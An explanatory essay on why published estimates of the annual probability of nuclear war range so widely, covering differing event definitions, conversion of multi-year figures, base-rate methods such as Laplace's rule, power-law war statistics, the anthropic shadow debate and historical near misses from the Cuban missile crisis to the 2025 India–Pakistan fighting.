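# Why estimates of the probability of nuclear war differ so widely

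## What the estimates measure and how far apart they are

A nuclear war is an armed conflict in which at least one side uses nuclear weapons. The only one so far was the Second World War, in which the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. No state has detonated a nuclear weapon against an adversary since, although nine states now have them. People have tried to estimate the chance of another nuclear war since the early 1950s. Early estimates came from American officials and from RAND, a research organisation close to the US military, and later ones came from academics, insurers and competitive forecasters. Most estimates give an annual probability, which is the chance of a nuclear war in a given year, or a probability over a longer period that can be converted into an annual one.

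Estimates differ widely. *War likelihood estimates (USG and insurance)* (ajj, 2022) lists public US government figures that fall from 10% a year at the very start of the Cold War to between 0.5% and 2% in the 1960s and 1970s and 0.1% in the 1980s. In 2005 the office of US Senator Richard Lugar asked 79 specialists in non-proliferation and national security about a nuclear attack within ten years, and their median answer works out to 2.2% a year. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 41 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, about a very large nuclear disaster. Their median answer works out to about 0.05% a year. Over an 85-year lifetime, 0.05% a year adds up to a 4% chance and 2.2% a year to an 85% chance. Commentators give even higher estimates in a crisis. Brookings' *How not to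 estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* lists estimates of 10% to 25% from the days after the October 2022 attack on the Kerch Bridge, and suggests that some commentators inflated theirs to put pressure on policymakers.

Some scholars doubt that any number means much for something that has happened in one conflict in eighty years, though the Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that policymakers may reason in probabilities even when nobody gives them an estimate. A good part of the gap between estimates exists because forecasters are estimating different things, not because they disagree about how dangerous the world is.

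### What counts as a nuclear war

Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, puts at one end of the range a few detonations at high altitude, or a demonstration strike, that might kill hardly anyone, and at the other end wars that kill billions. He wants the small wars in the same analysis because they make the large ones more likely. An estimator still has to pick a threshold, and the thresholds in the literature form a ladder:

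- **Nuclear use**: someone detonates a nuclear weapon against an adversary, however small the harm. Studies draw the lower edge in different places. A 1997 survey left out warning shots, while a 2018 forecast required at least one death.
- **Nuclear exchange**: both sides in a conflict use nuclear weapons. The attacks of 1945 do not qualify.
- **Nuclear catastrophe**: incidents with nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people within five years. Williams and colleagues chose this threshold. It goes by the name "large-scale nuclear war" in the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, which presents the same survey.
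- **The death of more than a tenth of humanity** within five years, or some 800 million people today.
- **Extinction**, which some studies widen to include a fall in the world's population below 5,000.

When the same people estimate the probability of increasingly severe outcomes, their numbers drop steeply. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. For the period to the end of 2030, its superforecasters gave a median estimate of 4% for a single nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people, 0.5% for the death of more than a tenth of humanity, and 0.001% for extinction. The first figure is 4,000 times the last, without any disagreement about the same outcome. However, only 37 of the 88 superforecasters answered the question about 1,000 deaths, so part of the drop from 4% to 0.5% comes from a change of respondents. *Global Catastrophic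 Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) found a smaller drop among participants at a conference in Oxford, who gave 30% for nuclear wars killing at least a million people before 2100, 10% for at least a billion and 1% for extinction.

The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war, one that would end humanity's prospects for good, at 0.1% by 2120, or roughly 0.001% a year. In 2019 Luisa Rodriguez, writing for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, put the chance of any nuclear war at 1.1% a year. The second figure is about 1,000 times higher, but both could be right because they measure different events. Rodriguez's estimate for a war between the United States and Russia is lower, at 0.38% a year.

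Estimates also differ in whose weapons they count. Lugar's office asked about "an attack involving a nuclear explosion occurring somewhere in the world", which includes terrorist attacks, and 79% of the respondents thought that terrorists, not a government, would carry it out. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, multiplied the survey's probabilities by that 79% to isolate nuclear terrorism. The same crude split puts the probability of an attack by a government at about 4% over ten years, or 0.4% a year, compared with 2.2% a year for any attack. The split assumes that respondents who expected terrorists and those who expected a government gave similar probabilities of an attack, which can't be checked from the shares alone. But it suggests that most of the highest survey figure has little to do with war between states.

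Barrett and colleagues modelled only wars that begin when American or Russian leaders mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch in response. Their figure excludes deliberate attacks and accidental launches.

### Turning a probability over many years into an annual one

Estimates cover different periods as well as different events. Hellman's chapter *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* analyzes nuclear deterrence with the methods engineers use to study accidents. Hellman declines to use the phrase "the probability of a nuclear war" because it has no meaning without a stated period.

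The conversion rests on a simple model. Suppose that the event has the same probability p in every year, whatever happened in the years before. The chance of getting through one year without it is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through T years without it is (1 − p)^T. The probability P that it happens at some point in those T years is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^T, and solving for p gives

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

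Williams and colleagues asked in 2024 about the period to 2045, so T is 21. Their specialists' median answer was 5%, which converts to 1 − 0.95^(1/21), or about 0.24% a year. The superforecasters' 1% becomes about 0.05% a year, and the 10% from a sample of the American public becomes 0.5%. Dividing by the number of years gives almost the same result when probabilities are this small, but it understates the annual figure when they are large. The political scientist Graham Allison and the former US defense secretary William Perry each put the probability of nuclear terrorism within a decade at 50%, which converts to 6.7% a year, not 5%. The formula can also convert an annual probability into one for a longer period. Bunn (2026) points out in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* that even a chance of one in a thousand a year adds up; over a century it comes to 9.5%.

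The weak point is the assumption of constant risk, which does not describe history realistically. Hellman reckons that the worst month of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis probably carried more than 10% of all the risk in the 66 years from 1955. That month was only 0.13% of the period, so it would have been about eighty times as dangerous as the average month. He still assumes constant risk because nobody knows when the next such month will come. Forecasters do not always make this assumption. The superforecasters of 2022 gave extinction a probability of 0.001% by 2030 and 0.074% by 2100, which makes the annual figure about eight times as high for the longer period. An annual probability calculated over a long period is therefore an average, and it may not fit any actual year.

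Some published percentages cannot by themselves be converted into a probability of nuclear use. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22% of 447 geopolitical analysts expect a state or terrorist group to use a nuclear weapon within ten years, down from 48% in the previous year's survey. These figures are shares of analysts. If every analyst put the chance at 45%, the share expecting nuclear use would be zero, and if every analyst put it at 55%, the share would be 100%. Other figures are conditional probabilities, the chance of one event given that another has happened. According to Bunn, US agencies in 2022 saw a 50% chance that Vladimir Putin would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. Converting that figure into a probability of nuclear use requires multiplying it by the chance that Crimea comes under threat, then adding the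 chance of nuclear use in all other circumstances.

### Who makes the estimates

Domain experts, or specialists, are people with professional experience or training in nuclear weapons policy. Williams and colleagues required five years of relevant work, or two years and a relevant graduate degree, and 110 specialists completed their main survey. Universities and think tanks were the specialists' most common employers. About 40% of the specialists were between 20 and 34 years old, too young to remember the Cold War. Other surveys use different criteria and can include very few specialists, such as the 1997 survey, which had eleven.

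The word "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, a series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments in a programme that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. Participants gave probabilities for events such as pandemics and changes of political leadership. Those with the most accurate forecasts, who beat both subject experts and intelligence analysts, became the superforecasters. Good Judgment Inc., a company that followed the project, has since recognised others with equivalent skill. Most of the evidence for superforecasters' accuracy concerns questions that resolve within one to six months, a much shorter period than a question about 2045 covers.

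Members of both groups disagree among themselves, and researchers usually report the median, the middle answer in a list sorted from lowest to highest. The specialists' median in 2024 was 5%, and the interquartile range, which holds the middle half of their answers, ran from 1% to 18.5%. So about a quarter of the specialists answered no higher than 1%, the superforecasters' median.

### Thirteen estimates side by side

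The table includes estimates from official bodies, insurers, the historical record, crisis models, surveys and forecasters. The figures for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the London insurance market Lloyd's come from the list that ajj compiled. Williams and colleagues report the 1997 and 2005 surveys. Rethink Priorities reports Good Judgment Inc.'s forecast and the 2015 poll by the Project for the Study of the 21st Century (PS21), a think tank.

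Rows with the same letter describe the same or nearly the same event. A is nuclear use by a state in war, and B is full-scale war between great powers. The rows for 2022 and 2024 each give estimates from two groups that answered the same question, with specialists listed before superforecasters.

| Year | Estimator | Event | Period | Stated figure | Annual figure | Same event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
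| 1970 | US Joint Chiefs of Staff, median | Nuclear war | One year | 0.5% | 0.5% | |
| 1983 | FEMA | Nuclear war | One year | 0.1% or less | 0.1% or less | |
| 1997 | 11 nuclear specialists | Use in combat, beyond a warning shot | 50 years | 29% | 0.68% | A |
| 2005 | Lugar survey, 79 specialists | Nuclear attack by anyone, anywhere | 10 years | 20% | 2.2% | |
| 2008 | Sandberg and Bostrom, conference participants | Nuclear wars kill at least 1 million | To 2100 | 30% | 0.39% | |
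| 2013 | Barrett and colleagues, model | US or Russian launch on a false alarm | One year | 0.9% | 0.9% | |
| 2015 | PS21, 50 specialists | NATO–Russia nuclear exchange | 20 years | 4.7% | 0.24% | |
| 2018 | Good Judgment Inc. superforecasters | Attack by a state that kills at least one person | To January 2021 | 1% | 0.40% | A |
| 2018 | Lloyd's | Destruction of every principal city in the US, Russia and China | One year | 1 in 910 | 0.11% | B |
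| 2019 | Rethink Priorities | Any nuclear war | One year | 1.1% (1.4% from the historical record alone) | 1.1% | A |
| 2021 | Hellman, model | Major nuclear war | One year | About 1% | About 1% | B |
| 2022 | Forecasting Research Institute, two groups | More than a tenth of humanity dead | To end of 2030 | 1%; 0.5% | 0.11%; 0.06% | Both groups |
| 2024 | Williams and colleagues, two groups | More than 10 million dead | To 2045 | 5%; 1% | 0.24%; 0.05% | Both groups |

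The highest annual figure is more than forty times the lowest. The three rows marked A differ by a factor of less than three, but the two marked B differ by a factor of nine, so estimates of the same event can still disagree.

Estimates on different rows of the ladder can also be checked against each other, because a broad event can never be less probable than a narrower one that it contains. Yet Hellman's figure of about 1% for a major nuclear war is higher than the 0.40% that superforecasters gave for any fatal nuclear attack by a state. Barrett and colleagues give 0.9% to launches on a false alarm alone, while the 2015 specialists gave 0.24% to a nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia from any cause. Lloyd's figure for the ruin of every principal city in three countries is twice what superforecasters gave in 2024 for 10 million deaths anywhere. Differences in definition cannot explain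 these reversals. The risk may have changed in the few years between estimates, but in the cases involving Hellman and Barrett, the higher number also comes from a model based on past crises and false alarms, and the lower one from a panel of people.

The A rows are also not independent, which makes their agreement somewhat weaker evidence. Rodriguez's 1.1% combines expert surveys and the 2018 superforecasts with the 1.4% historical rate, which is based on one war with nuclear use in the 74 years since nuclear weapons were invented.

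## Estimates from the historical record

Rodriguez's historical rate counts the war of 1945. Without it, there were no nuclear wars in the 81 years to 2026, which gives an annual rate of zero. Hardly anyone thinks the risk is zero, so an estimator who leaves out 1945 has to add something from outside the record, and that choice can change the estimate by more than a factor of ten.

### Turning zero events into a rate

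The oldest method is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century. If an event has happened S times in T trials, the rule gives a probability of (S + 1)/(T + 2) that it will happen in the next trial. The formula adds two imaginary trials to the real ones, one with the event and one without it. If each year is a trial, 81 years without nuclear war give a probability of 1/83, or about 1.2% a year.

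Laplace's rule assumes a uniform prior, meaning that every annual probability from 0% to 100% is equally plausible before any evidence is counted. Each year without nuclear war makes the high values less plausible, and after 81 such years the expected annual probability is 1/83. But a uniform prior is a strange starting point for nuclear war, because it implies a 50% chance of war in the first year and only a 1% chance that the annual probability is below 1%, where most published estimates lie.

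The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior that puts more weight on probabilities near 0% and 100%. This adds half an imaginary nuclear war and half an imaginary year without one to the record, so 81 years without nuclear war give an annual probability of 0.5/82, or about 0.6%. That is about half of Laplace's figure from the same record.

The same formula covers both priors. If a prior is equivalent to *a* imaginary wars and *b* imaginary years without one, the estimated annual probability after *T* real years without a nuclear war is *a*/(*a* + *b* + *T*). Someone who starts with a guess of 1% a year and gives it the weight of 100 years of evidence (*a* = 1, *b* = 99) ends at 1/181, or 0.55%, after 81 years. Someone who starts at 0.1% with the weight of 1,000 years ends at 1/1,081, or 0.09%, which is barely lower because 81 real years count for little against 1,000 imaginary ones.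 With so short a record, the estimate depends largely on the prior.

Laplace's rule also needs a definition of a trial, and nuclear history doesn't divide naturally into trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, illustrate the problem with two seismologists who have seen no earthquake for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and finds a 67% chance that the next decade will be quiet. Her assistant treats it as ten one-year trials and finds a 52% chance. Similarly, 81 years without nuclear war imply a 33% chance of one in the next 81 years if counted as a single trial, but a 50% chance if counted year by year.

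Each choice of time interval implies a different prior. Sevilla and Erdil remove this dependence by letting the intervals shrink towards zero. After T years without nuclear war, the chance of t more such years is then 1/(1 + t/T), which puts the risk for the coming year at 1/82, almost the same as Laplace's figure. They warn that their formula still includes an imaginary event, which makes low rates unlikely by assumption. The formula is a poor guide when there is good reason to expect a long wait, and estimators disagree about whether there is for nuclear war.

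The "rule of three" needs no prior, but it gives an upper bound instead of an estimate. The 95% upper bound is the annual probability at which 81 years without nuclear war would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Solving (1 − p)^81 = 0.05 gives about 3.6%. The shortcut 3/T, where T is the number of years, gives 3.7%, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Every annual figure in the table of thirteen estimates is below this bound.

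### How much 81 clean years can tell

The record still provides some evidence about the level of risk. If the annual probability of nuclear war were a constant p, the probability of 81 years without one would be (1 − p)^81. The last column below shows how someone who initially thought the five levels of risk equally likely, at 20% each, would revise those probabilities in light of the record.

| Annual probability | Chance of 81 clean years | Belief after the record |
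|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 96% | 40% |
| 0.25% | 82% | 34% |
| 1% | 44% | 18% |
| 2% | 19% | 8% |
| 5% | 1.6% | under 1% |

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is strong evidence against an annual probability of 5%. It would be about sixty times as likely if the annual probability were 0.05%, so even someone who initially thought 5% was ten times as likely as 0.05% should now think 5% is only about one-sixth as likely.

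The historical record does little to distinguish an annual probability of 0.05% from one of 1%. The chance of a record with no nuclear war is 96% at the lower probability and 44% at the higher, a ratio of 2.2. This is about as much evidence as a single toss landing heads gives that a coin has two heads. Someone who initially favoured 1% by ten to one would still favour it by more than four to one. For 0.05% and 0.25%, roughly the median estimates of superforecasters and specialists in 2024, the ratio is only 1.2. The record would have to reach about 310 years without nuclear war to favour 0.05% over 1% by twenty to one, and about 1,500 years to favour it over 0.25% by the same margin.

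High estimates, by contrast, can quickly become implausible. Scouras lists the physicist Richard Garwin's 2007 estimate of a 20% annual chance of nuclear terrorism against an American or European city. If the risk had stayed at that level, the chance of no attack in the 19 years since would have been 1.4%.

### Which past counts

All of these calculations assume that the relevant past is 81 years with no events. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament disagreed about this. Most of those who discussed the base rate, the frequency of an event in comparable past cases, put it at zero, because the bombings of 1945 killed far fewer than the tenth of humanity that the question required. Others took hostile use of nuclear weapons as the reference class, the set of cases treated as comparable, and counted one or two events in 77 years, depending on whether they grouped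 Hiroshima and Nagasaki together. Some excluded the Second World War as an outlier and also arrived at a base rate of zero. One team wrote that such choices shift the result by "an order of magnitude, or even more".

With Laplace's rule, counting 1945 as one event in 82 years gives 2/84, or 2.4% a year. Counting the two cities separately gives 3.6%, but this is hard to defend, since the same government dropped both bombs in the same war three days apart. Whether to count the war at all depends partly on why the observation period starts in 1945. Sevilla and Erdil point out that if the period is chosen to begin with an event, it will contain one whatever the true rate, so that event provides no information about the rate. On that view the estimate stays at 1/82. If the period instead starts with the first nuclear test, in July 1945, the bombings three weeks later count as an event and the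 estimate roughly doubles.

There are also historical arguments for and against counting the 1945 bombings. The bombings are the only direct evidence of what a government does when it has nuclear weapons and is fighting a total war. However, the United States had no reason to fear nuclear retaliation in 1945, and no country facing a nuclear-armed rival has been in that position since. One use in the first month and none in the next 81 years also looks more like a risk that fell than a constant one.

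An estimator could also count wars instead of years. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in 1999, and India and Pakistan exchanged strikes again in 2025. By Laplace's rule, three conflicts between nuclear-armed states without nuclear use give a 1 in 5 chance of nuclear use in the next one. Three conflicts in 81 years is 3.7% a year, and multiplying the two figures gives 0.74% a year. A stricter estimator who counts only Kargil gets 1/3 × 1/81, or 0.41%. Other estimators count crises and false alarms, which requires a judgement about how close each came to nuclear use. Without that judgement, adding cases changes the result little. With n cases, Laplace's rule gives n/(n + 2) × 1/81, which always stays below 1/81, or about 1.2% a year, because the rule adds one imaginary case of nuclear use no matter how many real cases are counted.

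Laplace's rule can give inconsistent estimates. India and Pakistan have both had tested nuclear weapons since 1998. From those 28 years without a nuclear war between them, the rule gives a probability of 1/30, or 3.3%, a year. That is almost three times its estimate for nuclear war anywhere in the world, although the world estimate includes such a war. The estimate for India and Pakistan is higher only because their record is shorter.

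Estimates also depend on whether the risk has been constant. If it was 2% a year until the end of 1991 and 0.1% a year afterwards, the chance of a clean record would be about 38%. A constant risk of 1.2% a year gives the same chance. The chance depends almost entirely on the sum of the risks over all 81 years, and many different histories have the same sum. Two people can therefore agree completely about the Cold War and the evidence it left, and still differ by a factor of twelve about the risk in the coming year. The tournament's forecasters also disagreed about this. One team described two camps, one that spread the probability evenly over time and another that treated the months after Russia's invasion of Ukraine as unusually dangerous.

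### What the sizes of past wars add

Because there is so little nuclear history, some researchers study wars in general. The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson argued in the 1940s that wars between states follow two patterns. They break out at random at a constant average rate, and their sizes follow a power law, in which the probability of a war with x deaths is proportional to x^(−α). Under a power law, very large wars are rare, but much less rare than a bell curve would suggest.

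Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, used modern methods to test whether the 95 wars between 1823 and 2003 began at a constant rate and whether their death tolls followed a power law. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the gaps between wars were consistent with a constant rate. The power law fitted the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, with an exponent α of about 1.53. At that value, wars with at least ten times a given large death toll are about a third as frequent as wars with at least that toll. The Second World War, with 16.6 million battle deaths, was therefore less anomalous than it seems.

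Clauset then asked whether the "long peace" since 1945 shows that large wars have become less likely. He defined a large war as one with at least 26,625 battle deaths, the top quarter of wars by size. There were 19 between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and only five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. He simulated many alternative histories by keeping the actual starting years and giving each war a size drawn at random from the historical sizes. Of these histories, 62% contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. By his calculation, the pattern would have to last about another 100 years before it could be statistically distinguished from luck. Even if no large wars occurred after 2003, the wait would be only a few decades shorter.

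If the old rate still holds, the chance of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War is 43% a century, or about 0.56% a year. In the 2024 survey, the superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 0.05% a year, which would mean that at most one in twelve wars of that size leads to a nuclear catastrophe. The specialists' estimate of 0.24% a year would mean that up to about two in five do. Anyone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate must think either that wars of that size have become less likely since 1945 or that the countries fighting them would nearly always stop short of massive nuclear attacks.

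The argument that wars have become less likely predates Clauset's test. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that violence has declined over centuries, measuring war deaths relative to the population of the time. That is the sensible measure for a person wondering about their own chance of dying in a war. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, object that it inflates old wars and so produces a decline almost by itself. Clauset adds that dividing by world population assumes that wars grow in proportion to it, though doubling Canada's population, for example, would not make a war in Yemen deadlier. He finds little evidence for the assumption.

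Cirillo and Taleb studied 565 conflicts from AD 1 to 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people. They found no trend in the gaps between large wars over the last 500 years, when the data are most reliable, and no statistically supportable decline in deaths even after rescaling for population. They also found that the true average size of a war is at least 1.5 times the average in the data, because so much of the expected harm comes from wars larger than any yet seen. To estimate the true average, they had to cap a war's deaths at the world population. The deadliest conflict in their data relative to world population, the Three Kingdoms wars in third-century China, killed about 19% of humanity. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Taleb and Cirillo argue that naive comparisons of yearly averages underestimate the risk of violent conflict.

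I don't read these results as proof that nothing has changed, and neither does Clauset. His test covers only 95 wars, and their sizes vary widely, so it has little power to detect a change. He concludes only that any change cannot have been dramatic. He accepts substantial evidence that mechanisms such as trade, alliances and democracy make war less likely. The global pattern may also hide opposite trends, with Europe becoming more peaceful while wars in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia became more common.

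Scouras notes that some scholars credit nuclear weapons with preventing large conventional wars between the major powers. If those scholars are right, estimates based on wars before 1945 overstate how often great powers will fight, but they may understate how many people would die in such a war.

*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) studies how wars become large by dividing each year's battle deaths by the previous year's, for conflicts between 1946 and 2008. The most common result was no change, partly because the dataset often spreads a war's total evenly over its years. A tenfold or even hundredfold increase was about as likely as a decrease of the same size. Civil wars tended to become less violent once they were very large, but wars between states showed a persistent risk of further escalation. Simulations without escalation could not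 produce wars as large as the real ones. The data contain no nuclear use, and only 18 wars between states lasted long enough to supply ratios. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that a war's first year reveals much about its eventual size, and so to be cautious about assuming that a future war between nuclear powers would stay small.

### Whether survivors can trust their own record

A more fundamental objection to relying on a clean record is that a nuclear war that killed everyone would have left nobody to count it. Every observer will therefore find a past without such a war, however dangerous the world is. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) gives the best-known version of this argument, though it deals mainly with natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes.

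In their simplest model, a catastrophe happens in some period with probability P, and humanity survives it with probability Q. Among the histories that still contain people at the end, the share with a catastrophe is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). Dividing P by that share gives the factor by which survivors would underestimate the risk if they simply trusted their record:

(1 − P + PQ)/Q

If a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening (P) and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it (Q), only one in eleven of the histories with survivors will include a catastrophe. An estimate based on those histories would be too low by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, which is why Ćirković and colleagues concluded that history gives no confidence at all about events that would certainly kill everyone.

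Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out our survival, which is also evidence and is more probable if catastrophes are rare. Suppose that the record covers n periods with k eruptions of a supervolcano, none of them fatal to humanity. The probability of that record is proportional to P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k) × Q^k. The last factor, the chance that humanity survived all k eruptions, doesn't depend on P, so it has no effect on which values of P the record supports. The best-supported value is the observed frequency k/n, as it would be for a coin.

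The figure of 5.5 comes from assuming that P is 50% and calculating how often survivors should find eruptions in their past, which is only about one in eleven periods. But we know the frequency and want to find P. If we knew only that humanity had survived many periods, we should suspect that P is very low. Learning that eruptions happened in one period out of eleven then raises our estimate to one in eleven, because the two effects cancel.

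Thomas also makes the point with two observers. Jack lives on Earth and would not exist if an eruption had killed everyone. Jill studies Earth's history from Mars, which has no such risk. She could have seen a dead Earth, so nobody would tell her to distrust the record. Yet she and Jack know the same facts about eruptions. Jack's only extra knowledge is that he is Jack, which Thomas argues has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt.

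The reply persuaded many readers. Toby Crisford had already criticised the idea in *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022). In the comments on Rose's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), a forum post about Thomas's paper, Trammell considered a case where the annual risk is either 50% or 10%, with both equally likely at first. After one year of survival, the probability that the risk is 50% falls to 36%. The two main theories of how to reason from one's own existence both give this answer, and one would update in the same way about a rainy climate after a dry day. Lukas Finnveden replied that the theories give slightly different answers, 36% and 39%, if there are two planets. Trammell traced the difference to a separate puzzle about how many observers there will ever be, and neither thought it rescued the original argument. A version of the shadow can hold only under unusual assumptions about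 which observers we should count ourselves among.

Even if Thomas is wrong, the correction would be very small for most of the estimates in this debate, because it depends on Q and few people think that a nuclear war would probably kill everyone. Scouras sees no credible scenario in which it would. In the 2022 tournament, the domain experts' median for extinction by 2030 was 0.02%, against 1% for the death of more than a tenth of humanity. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests a 2% chance of extinction even in wars that large, or a Q of about 98%. With P still at 50%, the factor falls from 5.5 to 1.01, so survivors would underestimate the risk by about 1%. For a war that kills 10 million people, or for the use of a single weapon, Q is so close to 100% that the correction is negligible.

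If the Cuban missile crisis had ended in nuclear war, a New Yorker born in 1980 might well not exist, but a historian in New Zealand probably would, and would know about the war. That historian is in the same position as Jill, and the New Yorker can rely on the same historical record.

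## Estimates from near misses and crisis models

Dozens of crises and false alarms since 1945 might have led to a second nuclear war, so estimators have more events to count than nuclear wars alone. Archives show roughly how often these near misses happened, but it is much harder to judge how likely each one was to end in nuclear use. People who sat in the same meetings have disagreed about this by a factor of more than thirty.

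### How a nuclear war could start

Barrett and colleagues distinguish three routes to nuclear war. In a deliberate attack, leaders understand the situation correctly and choose to strike. In an inadvertent attack, leaders mistakenly believe that they are under attack and launch in response. In an accidental or unauthorised launch, safeguards or procedures fail, and a weapon explodes or a missile launches without an order from the leaders.

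Measures that make one route to nuclear war less likely can make another more likely. Some governments keep missiles ready to launch at short notice so that no enemy can hope to destroy them on the ground. This discourages deliberate attack but makes a mistaken or accidental launch more likely. Fear of retaliation doesn't restrain a leader who believes that enemy missiles are already in flight. A crisis can also combine the routes, as in brinkmanship, when a leader deliberately raises the risk of an accident or a misjudgement to frighten the other side into backing down.

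Deliberate use may also look sensible to the leader who orders it. Bunn gives examples of leaders who expect an imminent attack, see no other way to save their regime, or fear losing their weapons unless they use them first. Governments have planned or considered nuclear use for each of these reasons.

### What happened in the best-known cases

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 was probably the most dangerous so far. The Soviet Union had secretly installed nuclear missiles in Cuba. US President John F. Kennedy responded with a naval blockade, while military advisers pressed him to bomb and invade the island. The advisers did not know that Soviet troops there had battlefield nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. After thirteen days the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles.

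Several dangerous incidents happened on 27 October alone. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (2020), Hellman describes how a Soviet missile crew in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane and killed its pilot. Kennedy and his advisers had agreed four days earlier to attack any site that did this, but Kennedy held back. Another U-2 got lost over the Arctic and entered Soviet airspace. The American fighters that took off to escort it home carried nuclear missiles, and only the pilots' own discipline prevented their use.

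On about the same day, American destroyers near Cuba dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Its captain had been out of contact with Moscow for two days and was unsure whether war had begun. He ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, but then decided to surface. Some accounts credit the second captain, Vasili Arkhipov, with refusing to allow a launch. The submarine's communications officer said instead that Arkhipov helped to calm the captain, and that the crew never came close to firing on purpose. Lewis and Aghlani (2016), in *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons*, write that the submarines' officers could launch without orders from Moscow. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, found that sources conflict on this point.

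False alarms can also happen without a crisis. In November 1979 a technician at NORAD, the US and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, loaded a training tape simulating an attack into a live computer. Officers checked the resulting warning against satellites and radars, which had detected no missiles. In 1980 a faulty computer chip set off another false alarm, and American bomber crews prepared to take off.

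In September 1983, when US-Soviet relations were very poor, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be false and did not pass it on as an attack. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missile launches. Six weeks later NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise that simulated a nuclear attack in western Europe. Soviet leaders, who already feared a real attack, moved some of the leadership to a bunker and put nuclear bombers on runway alert. Historians still disagree about how worried they were and whether they came close to attacking first.

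In January 1995 scientists launched a research rocket from Norway. Russian radar operators thought it might be a Trident missile from an American submarine, and the warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who decided not to respond. Barrett and colleagues know of no other case in which a false warning led an American or Russian leader to consider immediate nuclear retaliation.

Two recent cases began with conventional fighting. In 2022, during Russia's war on Ukraine, US agencies put the chance of nuclear use at 50% if Crimea came under threat. Russian troops withdrew from the city of Kherson that November, but the Ukrainian army never reached Crimea, so nobody can check the estimate against the outcome. In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for four days with aircraft, missiles and drones, then stopped, as they had in earlier crises. According to Bunn, this was the first large-scale fighting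 of its kind between nuclear-armed states and included the deepest strikes between the two countries in fifty years.

### Luck or safeguards

One reading of this history is that the world has been lucky. In *Too Close for Comfort*, a study for the London think tank Chatham House, Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) listed 13 cases since 1962 in which nuclear weapons were nearly used. They concluded that the risk is higher than people had thought. The Taipei Times (2014) quotes their finding that individuals had several times prevented disaster, "often in disobedience of protocol and political guidance". If safety depends on the right person being on duty, the wrong person will eventually be there. The University of Bristol, where co-author Benoît Pelopidas worked, stresses in its announcement of the study, *Report reveals 13 'disturbing' nuclear near-misses*, that the danger did not end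 with the Cold War.

The French strategist Bruno Tertrais reviewed much the same history and concluded in 2017 that no incident since the Second World War had come close to nuclear war. On this reading, near misses show that safeguards and caution worked, because staff checked alarms against other sensors and leaders looked for reasons not to launch. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz went further and argued that deterrence makes the probability of nuclear war almost zero. In a well-known debate with Waltz, Scott Sagan replied that deterrence cannot rule out accidents, false alarms and unintended escalation.

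Both sides accept most of the facts but disagree about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. If Petrov had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to believe him, ground radars would have failed to confirm any missiles, and the Soviet leader would have had to order a launch. People who think each of these barriers was strong count the 1983 false alarm as a minor incident, while those who think frightened leaders with only minutes to decide would have accepted the satellite report count it as a narrow escape.

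The number of barriers left in each incident is therefore important evidence. Historians know this number fairly well for some accidents. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two nuclear bombs. On one of them, five of the six safety devices failed. The sixth worked, which gives some support to confidence in safeguards, but a system that loses five of its six barriers in one accident can't be relied on many times. For B-59, nobody knows how many barriers were left, because the witnesses disagree.

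Routine alarms are better evidence for the view that safeguards work. From 1977 to 1983, American warning staff handled 999 initial alarms. Only six reached the next level of review, and none reached the president. This suggests that in peacetime the system filters out false alarms well before anyone has to make a desperate decision. The figures are much weaker evidence about a crisis, when staff expect an attack.

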